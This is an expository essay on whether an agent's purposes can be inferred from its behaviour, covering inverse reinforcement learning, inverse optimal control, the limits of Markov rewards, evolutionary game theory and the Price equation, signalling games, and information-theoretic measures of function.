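A rat is in a cage with two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay where it is or cross to the other room. We see it cross from A to B and then stay in B. If the reward depends only on which room the rat is in, the inequalities reduce to the requirement that the reward for B be at least as large as the reward for A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this, as do 3 and 50, or 0 and 0. In fact, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequalities for any policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and Russell treat this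 as a central difficulty and suggest choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This excludes the zeros, but it is a rule of thumb that nothing in the rat's behaviour supports.

Observing an agent in more situations can help us infer its reward. Suppose the agent chooses partly at random, favouring better actions, and we know how it turns rewards into choices. How often it chooses each action then shows how strongly it prefers one to another. Under this assumption, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an agent's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to an added constant.

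Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume that people are rational. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a map from rewards to policies that contains all the person's skills and biases. Any reward is consistent with any policy, because some planner maps that reward to that policy. Watching the person in more environments does not remove this ambiguity.

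It is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three explanations that fit any policy:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
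- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest.

Each of these explanations needs only a few more lines of code than the policy itself. Any explanation of the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so none can be much simpler than these. Reversing the signs in an explanation that we find sensible also gives one that fits the policy. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and play well, or she may want to lose and be extremely bad at losing. The two descriptions are almost exactly the same length.

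These results hold for any programming language in which the constructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is, for example how much the last digits of somebody's social security number affect what they will pay for chocolate. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person. If the claim is false, the sensible explanation may be as simple as the others, but we still could not use simplicity to determine whether the chess player wants to win.

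Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge one another's wishes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply. The need for these assumptions makes it hard to meet the requirement that a part or system can malfunction. If we infer a reward by assuming that the behaviour is optimal, the behaviour can never fall short of it, but if we allow for mistakes, we can't identify the reward from behaviour alone.

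### When the form of the objective is restricted

A claim about an objective can be false once we limit which objectives are allowed. Suppose the rat now crosses between the rooms at every step, forever. If rewards depend only on the room, the inequalities require A to be worth at least as much as B and B at least as much as A. The two rewards must then be equal, which makes every other policy optimal too. So no reward for rooms alone can single out the rat's pacing, though adding a reward for crossing easily can.

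The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked a more exact version of this question in 1964. A feedback rule is *stabilising* if it brings a system back to rest. Is every stabilising rule for a linear system the best one for some reasonable cost? Let x be a deviation that grows if left alone, as the lean of a balanced pole does, and let u be the correction:

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −kx

Together these give dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so every k above 1 removes the deviation in the end. Now charge for both the deviation and the effort by integrating qx² + ru² over time, where q is not negative and r is positive. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

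(q + rk²) / (2(k − 1))

and this is smallest when

k² − 2k = q/r

At k = 3 the ratio q/r is 3, so somebody who corrects at this strength behaves as if a squared deviation mattered three times as much as an equal squared effort. At k = 2 the ratio is 0 and only effort counts. Doing nothing would then be better, since it takes no effort, so k = 2 is optimal only among rules that bring the deviation back to zero. Between 1 and 2 the ratio is negative, which the cost function does not allow.

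Weak corrections are never optimal because they let the deviation last so long that they take more effort in total. With k = 1.5, the integral of the squared deviation is 1 and that of the squared effort is 2.25. With k = 2, they are 0.5 and 2. Both integrals are larger under the weaker rule, so no relative weighting of deviation and effort could justify it.

Kalman's answer for linear systems in general was also no. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), he characterised exactly which feedback rules are optimal in this sense. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) turns the question into a test that a computer can run. The program searches for quadratic costs that would make a given linear rule optimal, and the rule passes if the program finds any.

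A slightly wider class of costs removes the restriction again. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves, for linear systems that change in discrete steps, that every stabilising feedback is optimal for some positive quadratic cost, provided that the cost may include products of the deviation and the correction. The balanced pole shows how this works in continuous time. The rule k = 1.5, which no cost could justify before, is the best one for

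1.25x² + 2xu + u²

The middle term is negative whenever the correction opposes the deviation, so it partly pays the controller for correcting, whatever the correction achieves.

We have to know something besides the behaviour to decide whether such a term is allowed. If x were the lean of a person's body, we might be able to decide by measuring how much energy the muscles use. Biologists impose a similar restriction when they assume that a cell maximises its growth.

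Even if the claim that a system is optimal could have been false, its truth may not show that the system has a purpose. Suppose it is 20 degrees outside the heated room, and let x be the room's temperature minus 20, so that dx/dt = −x + u. Proportional control with u = −4x is optimal for a cost ratio of 24. The thin partition to the cellar obeys the same equation, so it is optimal for the same cost. Kalman's test therefore does not meet the fourth requirement, that some systems should have no purposes. The test relies on somebody having first decided that u is an action.

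### Goals that no reward expresses

Unrestricted rewards fit every behaviour, but Markov rewards leave out some ordinary goals. Imagine a driver who travels between two towns on a fixed timetable and wants to keep to the same side of the road in both. Left is fine and right is fine, as long as she does not change. Her choice of side doesn't affect which town she is in next. Write V(L, R) for the total value of driving on the left in the first town and on the right in the second, and similarly for the other policies. Each total is a sum of what she earns in the first town and what she earns in the second, so

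V(L, L) + V(R, R) = V(L, R) + V(R, L)

If both consistent policies were worth more than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the mirror image of this example, where the agent has to take different actions in the two states. Any Markov reward that makes those two policies optimal also makes the two unwanted ones optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general pattern. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it can be defined by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. The agent can then combine any allowed action in one state with any allowed action in another. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

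Abel and colleagues imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions Bob might go through. For each kind, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. In small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the goals of people or animals, but the experiment shows that these failures are common.

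Another of their theorems, more relevant to purposes, shows that a task can be expressible by a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A purpose is supposed to remain the same when circumstances change, so a reward that has to change with the environment while the task stays the same cannot be the purpose.

A reward can express the driver's goal if the state records which side she last drove on, because a single step can then be rewarded for repeating that side. Which goals a reward can express therefore depends on how the modeller describes the states. If the state contains the whole history, the modeller can still express the driver's goal, but can also reward exactly what happened and nothing else.

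### Preferences behind the numbers

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) begin with preferences instead of policies. They define a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of lotteries that yield different histories with given probabilities. They then ask which rankings a reward can represent.

The first part of the answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It has four conditions:

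- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

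An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

Not every reasonable goal meets the four conditions. Completeness excludes finding justice and mercy impossible to compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. Independence excludes a common attitude to risk that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a lottery that gives five million with probability 0.10, one million with probability 0.89 and nothing otherwise. The same people often prefer a 0.10 chance of five million to a 0.11 chance of one million. If u is utility, the first choice implies that 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*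 (2024) concludes that anyone who writes a goal as a reward has already excluded incomparable values and the kind of caution in Allais's example. Defenders of the conditions can reply that the Allais choices are a mistake. If so, the theorem describes what a rational agent's goals must be like, but people also have goals when they are not being rational.

With the four conditions in place, a reward always exists if it may depend on the whole history. One simply pays the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that one further condition is necessary and sufficient. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Adding the same first step t to two histories may shrink the strength of the preference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step, but may do nothing else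 to it. The utility of a history that starts with t and continues with h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Suppose a library has two books, and a reader wants to return whichever one she borrowed. She prefers returning the first book if she borrowed the first, and returning the second if she borrowed the second. By the formula, the difference in utility between the two returns is the same number in both cases, multiplied by a factor that is never negative. The difference cannot change sign as her preference does, so no Markov reward expresses her goal. If she carries a receipt that she can see when she returns the book, the later step includes which book she borrowed, and a Markov reward can express her goal.

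Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar conclusion from preferences over sequences of states. In their setting, the agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. A simple sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity condition.

On this approach, a single reward, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to words, and rules such as "add them up and take the expected value" to a grammar. The resulting expression means a preference ordering over policies, so two rewards mean the same thing if they lead to the same ordering. For example, a runner preparing for a marathon might reward herself whenever she is faster than the day before. On that rule alone, she could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. If she also subtracts an equal amount for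 each loss of speed, she has changed the syntax of her marathon goal but not which training plan is best for it.

A constant reward makes the observed behaviour optimal but ranks all policies equally, whereas a reward for each prescribed action ranks the observed policy above the others. Both rewards fit the rat that crosses to B and stays there. The rat's behaviour can show at most which policies come first in its ordering, and most of the ordering concerns policies it never follows.

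Abel and Ho's proposal makes it easier to compare ways of writing goals, including rewards, logical formulas and short programs. It does not explain how a system comes to have one preference ordering rather than another. In the proposal, the meaning of a reward is another mathematical object that the modeller supplies, whereas the meaning of "cat" involves actual cats. The proposal therefore comes no closer to meeting the fifth requirement, that a purpose should come out of the model and not go into it.

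In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) also define a goal as a preference, in their case over probability distributions of experiences. They use the goal to decide what the states are. Somebody who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as one state. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that do not. This plausibly explains why the driver should remember which side she was on and the reader which book she borrowed. In both cases, though, the modeller has to know the goal before choosing the states.

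## Purposes as payoffs in games and in natural selection

An objective function ranks one agent's possible actions, but the best action often depends on what others do. Whether an animal should fight over food, for example, depends on whether its rival will fight back. Game theory models such cases as games, each defined by its players, the actions available to each player, and the payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which no player would gain by changing only their own action. If players may choose at random between actions, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium.

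A social scientist might object that most of the explaining happens before the calculation starts. If workers go on strike, a modeller can treat either the union or each worker as the player, and can count the payoffs in wages or in the respect of workmates. Someone who asks what the strike is for wants to know which of these descriptions is right, but the modeller has to assume an answer to set up the game.

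Evolutionary game theory partly avoids assuming what its players want. The players are organisms that inherit their behaviour, and the payoffs are effects on reproduction, which a field biologist could in principle measure without asking what any animal wants. The modeller still has to supply the list of actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), cultural models often use a payoff such as money or land, on the assumption that people always want more of it. These models therefore still take wants as an input.

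### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price published the standard example in 1973. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its payoff by C. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. With V = 2 and C = 4, two hawks average −1 each, since each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves share the resource and get 1 each. These payoffs are changes from a baseline number of offspring, so −1 means one fewer than usual.

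Let x be the share of hawks, and let the animals meet at random. A hawk's average payoff is then 2 − 3x and a dove's is 1 − x. If each type multiplies at a rate set by its payoff, its share of the population follows the *replicator equation*:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its payoff and f̄ is the population's mean payoff. For hawks this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

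The share of hawks grows when it is below half and shrinks when it is above half, so any population with both types approaches an even split, where each type gets a payoff of 0.5.

The mean payoff is 1 − 2x². In a population of doves, each would get 1, but if a few hawks appear, selection lowers the mean to 0.5. So selection does not maximise the group's mean payoff. It does steadily raise x(1 − x), but this only measures how evenly the two types are mixed, and Conley's theorem guarantees some such quantity for any system that settles. It is also hard to see the individual animals as maximising anything, because at the even split a hawk, a dove and an animal that tosses a coin all earn 0.5, so no behaviour earns less than another.

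Maynard Smith defined a strategy as stable if it resists invaders. If π(a|b) is the payoff of strategy a against strategy b, then σ is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* if, for every other strategy μ, either π(σ|σ) is greater than π(μ|σ), or the two are equal and π(σ|μ) is greater than π(μ|μ). Suppose σ plays hawk half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against σ, so whether σ is stable depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability p, σ earns 1.5 − 2p, while the mutant earns 1 − 2p² against itself. The difference is 2(p − ½)², which is positive for every p except ½, so σ is evolutionarily stable.

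The result depends on who meets whom. Suppose a fraction ε of each animal's contests are against its own type and the rest are against random opponents. When hawks are rare, a hawk earns 2 − 3ε and a dove earns 1. Hawks therefore cannot invade a population of doves if ε exceeds one third. Animals that live near their relatives may well meet their own type this often.

R. A. Fisher had used the same kind of reasoning in 1930, before anyone applied game theory to biology. He argued that whenever males are scarcer than females, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. This explains why northern elephant seals produce about as many males as females, even though most males never mate. Someone who assumes that traits are for the good of the species would find no use for the surplus males.

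### Games that never settle

In rock–paper–scissors, the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The equal mix of the three actions is the only candidate for an evolutionarily stable strategy, but it fails because it scores 0 against rock, the same as rock scores against itself. When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares stays constant. A population that starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors has a product of 1/32. It can't reach the equal mix, where the product is 1/27, so it cycles forever. Because the population keeps returning to the same mixes, no quantity that depends only on the mix can keep rising.

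Some other rules for updating behaviour do reach the equal mix, but no rule that is continuous, involves no chance and depends only on the current state leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves this using a game with two players and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Under any such rule, the states to which play can return, allowing arbitrarily small nudges, are not exactly the equilibria. If they were, the rule would continuously shrink the space of all strategy combinations, which has no hole, onto a ring, which has one. This is impossible, much as a drumskin cannot be pulled onto its rim without tearing.

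Games with a whole loop of equilibria are exceptional. For any ordinary game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that reaches equilibrium by heading straight for a chosen one, slowing to a stop at any other equilibrium on the way. But somebody must first find the chosen equilibrium and write it into the rule, as a user sets a thermostat's dial. Finding an equilibrium is also computationally hard in general. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a computationally tractable rule that converged to equilibria, then P would equal PPAD, meaning that equilibria would be easy to compute.

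When payoffs run from 0 to 1, the theorem also holds for approximate equilibria within about 0.09 of the best response, and there it covers a range of games, not only the exceptional one. However, some random rules almost certainly reach approximate equilibria. Real populations are subject to chance, so the theorem does not show that they fail to settle. It does weaken the idea that players head for a game's equilibrium, since the payoffs alone do not ensure that they reach it.

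### The Price equation

The replicator equation predicts what a population will do once someone supplies the payoffs. An equation that Price had published in 1970 describes selection in any population, whatever the mechanism. Let z be a parent's value for some trait, w its number of offspring divided by the population's average, and Δz the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. Then the change in the mean of z over a generation is

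Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance, which is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z, is positive when parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. The equation follows from subtracting the parents' mean, E(z), from the offspring's mean, E(w(z + Δz)), which leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since w averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance.

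Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared Price's equation to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is useful for a child learning the game. He accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection.

Covariance between a trait and fitness may be a reasonable definition of selection, but it is far too broad to define function. Gardner stresses that it also applies outside biology. Suppose we compare the pebbles on a beach before and after a century of waves, counting each survivor as its own offspring. Hardness covaries with fitness because hard pebbles last longer, but lasting longer is not the function of a pebble's hardness. A defender of the selected-effects account can exclude the pebbles by requiring reproduction, as Millikan and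 Neander in effect do, but that requirement does not come from the equation.

The Price equation also does not settle whom a trait benefits. Biologists argued for decades over whether altruism spreads by helping relatives or by helping groups. As Gardner explains, one can split the same covariance into effects on an individual's own fitness and on its relatives' fitness, or into differences between groups and differences within them. Both sums are correct, so the equation does not determine whether an altruistic act is for the family or for the group.

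### Selection of and selection for

Here are four animals whose hearts differ.

| Animal | Strong pumping | Loud thump | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean number of offspring is 2, so w is 1.5 for the first two animals and 0.5 for the others. For pumping, the average of wz is 0.75 and the product of the averages is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.25. If offspring inherit their parents' hearts exactly, the share of the population with strong pumping rises from half to three quarters. All of these figures are the same for the thump.

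The philosopher Elliott Sober describes such a case as selection *of* both traits but selection *for* only the one that causes the difference in offspring. In his example, a toy sieves balls by size, and the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. In the animals, changing one trait at a time would show which trait is selected for. If an animal with a loud heart still has three offspring when the sound is muffled, but only one when the pumping is weakened, there is selection for pumping but not for the sound.

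More data would help if strong pumping and loud thumping did not always occur together. If we add a strong, quiet animal with three offspring and a weak, loud one with one, the thump still covaries with fitness, but a regression on both traits attributes the whole effect to pumping. This works only if nothing unmeasured affects both a trait and fitness. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, imagine that rainfall u determines both an animal's weight, x = u, and its fitness, w = u². Then w = x², with derivative 2x, although weight has no effect on fitness. They recommend the *causal derivative*, which requires a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To compute it, one multiplies the derivatives along each path from the trait to fitness and adds the products. No path leads from weight to fitness, so the causal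 derivative is zero.

Such a diagram can express a selected effect. Pumping is the function of hearts if, among the ancestors, a path led from heart strength through pumping to offspring, the derivative along that path was positive, and the resulting covariance helped to make today's hearts common. This account separates functions from side effects and, like other historical accounts, allows for malfunction. A modeller can determine the number of offspring without assuming what hearts are for, but needs experiments or background knowledge of physiology to draw the arrows.

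Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, find that even measuring how much of a change is due to selection requires causal assumptions. Suppose that one of the three offspring of each strong-hearted animal has a weak heart. Half of the eight offspring then have strong hearts, as half of the parents did, so the total change is zero. If all parents had equally many offspring, with the same rate of faulty inheritance, the share would have fallen to one third, so selection made a difference of +1/6. With perfect inheritance the share would have risen to three quarters, so faulty inheritance made a difference of −1/4. The two differences do not add up to zero, because the animals with faulty inheritance are also the ones with the most offspring. Any division of the total into two separate causes is therefore partly a convention.

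Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, argues that these comparisons with imaginary populations have too little justification and that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account. But the rainfall example shows that derivatives can also mislead when the model omits a common cause.

### Organisms as maximisers

*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes two ways biologists use "fitness". They use it to measure how traits spread, and also as the goal that explains how an organism's parts fit together. The second use needs an argument because evolution by natural selection guarantees only the first.

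Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, looks for a purpose in Fisher's fundamental theorem, which equates the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection with the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so selection always seems to push fitness upwards. Mean payoff can still fall in the hawk-dove game because the theorem leaves out part of the change. When a quarter of the animals are hawks, the spread of the type with the higher payoff raises the mean payoff at a rate of 0.047, but the extra fights lower it at a rate of 0.141, an effect that is not part of selection as the theorem defines it.

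The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove that selection makes organisms act as maximisers. His Formal Darwinism project compares the Price equation for gene frequencies with an optimisation problem in which an organism "chooses" among possible phenotypes to maximise fitness. Roughly, he shows that every organism has the best possible phenotype if and only if selection changes no gene frequency and no possible variant would spread.

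This describes what an optimum would look like but doesn't show that a population will reach one. Suppose that animals with two copies of gene A have a fitness of 0.8, those with two copies of gene S have 0.2, and those with one of each have 1. Selection stops changing the frequencies when a fifth of the genes are S, at which point only 32% of the animals have the best phenotype. Grafen's result still holds, because a gene that gave every carrier that phenotype would spread, but such a gene may never arise. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, acknowledges that the maximisation results rest on explicit genetic assumptions and expresses hope for a more direct argument.

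*The inclusive fitness controversy* distinguishes choosing to study apparent design from claiming that selection reliably makes organisms close to optimal. It questions that claim because cumulative improvement depends on a stable environment, favourable genetics and how strong chance effects are.

Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), asks when biologists may speak of an organism's goals. His main condition is *unity of purpose*, meaning that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Some genes break this unity by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs while lowering its chance of survival. An animal that carries such a gene has traits that evolved for conflicting reasons, so no single goal fits them all. Okasha's condition is stricter than being well adapted, and it makes having a goal partly an empirical matter.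 Applying it requires knowing what each trait evolved for, which in turn requires a causal model. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* would allow biologists to ask what a selfish gene is "trying" to do, as long as they also use formal population genetics.

### How a signal acquires a role

Payoffs can also give a role to something that had none. In a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, a sender observes whether state 1 or state 2 holds and sends signal A or B. A receiver, who sees only the signal, performs act 1 or act 2. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act's number matches the state's, and 0 otherwise. Brian Skyrms later put such games into evolving populations.

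Consider only two codes. Under the first, A goes with state 1 and act 1, and B with state 2 and act 2. Under the second, the signals are swapped. Let x be the share of senders who use the first code and y the share of receivers who do. A sender on the first code succeeds with probability y and one on the second with probability 1 − y, and similarly for receivers, so the replicator equation gives

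dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

If x + y starts above 1, the first code takes over, and if it starts below 1, the second does. A small accident in the first generation can therefore decide whether A brings about act 1 or act 2. The modeller does not specify the signal's role, and the role does not depend on what the signals are made of. Once a code is established, a sender who gives A in the wrong state is making a mistake by the standard of that code. The sender and receiver receive the payoff jointly, so dividing the credit between them would need a further method, such as the Shapley value.

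The model assumes that the right act is worth 1 to both players, so the value of matching acts to states is still an input. It also shows only that signals could have arisen this way. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy add that nobody doubted signals were possible, and that a suitable choice of dynamics and starting point can produce nearly any result. Attributing a selected effect to a real signal requires knowing that signal's actual history.

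Signals may also fail to acquire distinct roles. With three equally likely states, senders may use A in state 1 and B in states 2 and 3, while receivers respond to A with act 1 and to anything else with act 2. They succeed two thirds of the time, and neither side can gain by changing alone. The third signal has no role, and measures of information can quantify how much information B still gives the receiver about the state. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger found that populations quite often end up in such partial codes. The number of possible strategies grows quickly, from 16 with two states to 729 with three and 65,536 with four.

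Even with only two states, a code can fail to evolve if one state is more likely than the other. If state 1 holds nine times out of ten, a receiver who always performs act 1 succeeds 90% of the time while ignoring the signals. When most receivers do this, senders gain almost nothing by distinguishing the states, and the population may continue without a code.

Conflicting interests are a more basic obstacle. Suppose senders benefit from act 1 in every state, while receivers still need to match their act to the state. Senders who always give whichever signal produces act 1 will spread, until the signal no longer depends on the state and receivers gain nothing by responding to it.

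## Purposes and meaning in information theory

In the signalling games, a signal acquired a role because it helped receivers match their acts to the state. Information theory measures how much a signal tells a receiver about the state without mentioning acts or payoffs. It starts from uncertainty. If a variable X has the value x with probability p(x), its *entropy* in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

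If X has four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find the right one. The *mutual information* between X and another variable Y is the average amount by which learning Y lowers the entropy of X.

In the partial code with three equally likely states, senders gave signal A in state 1 and signal B in states 2 and 3. The entropy of the state is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Signal A leaves no uncertainty about the state. Signal B, which senders give two thirds of the time, leaves 1 bit, so on average 0.667 bits remain and the mutual information between signal and state is 0.918 bits. The mutual information would be the same if the receivers ignored the signals.

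Claude Shannon, who published information theory in 1948, wanted to know how accurately a telecommunication line can transmit messages. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) notes that he explicitly set aside what the messages mean. This was sensible, since a line has to carry messages equally well whatever they mean, but as a result the theory can't distinguish functions from side effects. For example, doctors listen to the thump of a heart because it carries information about the state of the valves, but informing doctors is not the thump's function.

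The philosopher John Collier nonetheless suggested, in *Information Theory as a General Language for Functional Systems*, that information could be a common language for everything people call a function, from the role of a television component to the control of a bacterium's genes. Using it that way requires adding a reason why some bits matter more than others.

### Distortion and growth

*Rate–distortion theory* gives the fewest bits a description needs if some errors are acceptable. The engineer supplies a distortion measure, which assigns a number to how bad it is to report one thing when another is true, and a limit D on the average distortion. The minimum number of bits is the smallest mutual information between truth and report that keeps the average distortion within D.

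Suppose a weather station observes whether it is raining and whether it is windy, and all four combinations are equally likely. If mistakes about either are unacceptable, the report needs 2 bits. If only mistakes about rain matter, it needs 1 bit. If the users can also tolerate being wrong about rain 11% of the time, it needs 1 − h(0.11), or about half a bit, where h(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. The number of bits changes because the users' requirements do, even though the weather is the same in all three cases.

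In 1956 the engineer John Kelly valued information by the money a gambler could make with it. Two horses are equally likely to win, a winning bet returns twice the stake, and a tip is right with probability q. The gambler bets all her money on each race, putting a share q on the tipped horse and 1 − q on the other. Her money then grows, in doublings per race, at an average rate of

q log₂(2q) + (1 − q) log₂(2(1 − q)) = 1 − h(q)

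This is exactly the mutual information between the tip and the winner, and no other way of dividing her money does better in the long run. With q = 0.89, her money doubles about every two races. To maximize her expected wealth after ten races, she should instead bet everything on the tipped horse each time, although she would then have a more than two-thirds chance of ruin. The tip's value to her therefore depends on whether she wants long-run growth or the highest expected wealth after ten races.

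The same calculation applies to a growing population. For example, a plant might be able to take either a wet-weather or a dry-weather form in a place where half the years are wet. A plant with the right form leaves 4 offspring and one with the wrong form leaves none. Without a cue about the weather, the population grows fastest if half the seedlings take each form, and it then doubles every year. With a perfect cue, which carries one bit of information about the weather, the population quadruples, so the cue adds one doubling a year. If plants with the wrong form leave 1 offspring instead, the population multiplies by 2.5 without the cue, and the cue adds log₂(4/2.5), or 0.68 doublings a year. If both forms always leave 4, the cue adds nothing to growth, though it still carries one bit about the weather.

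A biologist has a better reason than the gambler to use growth, because types that grow faster come to make up most of the population. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object generally to starting from a utility or a distortion, arguing that the resulting information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal rather than for the system.

### Functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak suggested in 2003 that one could measure how rare it is for a molecule to do a given job. Robert Hazen, Szostak and two colleagues developed the idea in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). Let x be a function, such as binding a certain molecule, and let E be a degree of success at it, such as the strength of binding. If F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that do x at least as well as E, the *functional information* is

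I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

If every configuration reaches the level, this is 0 bits. If only one of N configurations does, it is log₂ N.

One of their examples is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main and Maple Streets. They guess that about 1,000 sequences would work, including FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN. There are 26¹⁰ possible sequences, so the functional information is about 37 bits (the paper gives 36). If the message only had to bring the brigade some of the time, more sequences would qualify and the functional information would be lower.

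Researchers can take measurements relevant to functional information in RNA. *RNACompress*, a paper on a method for measuring the complexity of RNA structures, reports that Carothers and colleagues compared eleven RNAs that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. The RNAs that bound GTP more tightly tended to have more intricate folded structures, and the paper's own method gave a consistent result. Intricacy is only a stand-in for functional information, because no laboratory can test every sequence. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible RNAs 100 units long, but experiments start from random pools of about 10¹⁴. If only one molecule in such a pool binds tightly enough, researchers can estimate its functional information at about 46.5 bits. The pool is too small to provide estimates for anything much rarer.

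Functional information also depends on the environment. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) describes how the functional information of an HIV enzyme falls when patients take drugs that block the enzyme and rises again as the virus evolves resistance.

*Living is information processing* (2012) describes Szostak's functional information as "a design brief, without implying a designer". The measure allows different materials to serve the same function, since any configuration that performs the function counts, and a configuration that falls below the threshold E can count as defective. But someone has to specify both the function x and E, and one could calculate the functional information of hearts for thumping at 40 decibels as well as for pumping blood.

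### A proposed law

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose that functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend this as a law of nature for stars and minerals as well as organisms. They describe selection for persistence both in things that resist decay, such as minerals, and in things that use energy to keep going, such as flames and cells. They also think selection favours systems that can keep developing new functions.

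Part of the law follows from the definition. If half of 1,024 possible sequences reach the current standard, the definition gives 1 bit. If selection then raises the standard until only the best sequence passes, the count must rise to 10 bits. We don't yet know whether stars and minerals undergo selection for anything we can identify beforehand.

Wong and colleagues offer a possible test on Saturn's moon Titan. Acetylene that forms in the atmosphere may turn into graphene, a sheet of carbon atoms, on the surface. Graphene stores hydrogen well, and the stored hydrogen could help replace the methane on which Titan's organic chemistry depends. If there is selection for storing hydrogen, it should favour graphene over acetonitrile, which stores hydrogen poorly. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission will be able to look for organic compounds on the surface. But finding graphene would not show that it is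 there because it stores hydrogen. And someone who took the function to be trapping nitrogen would rank acetonitrile above graphene, which contains no nitrogen.

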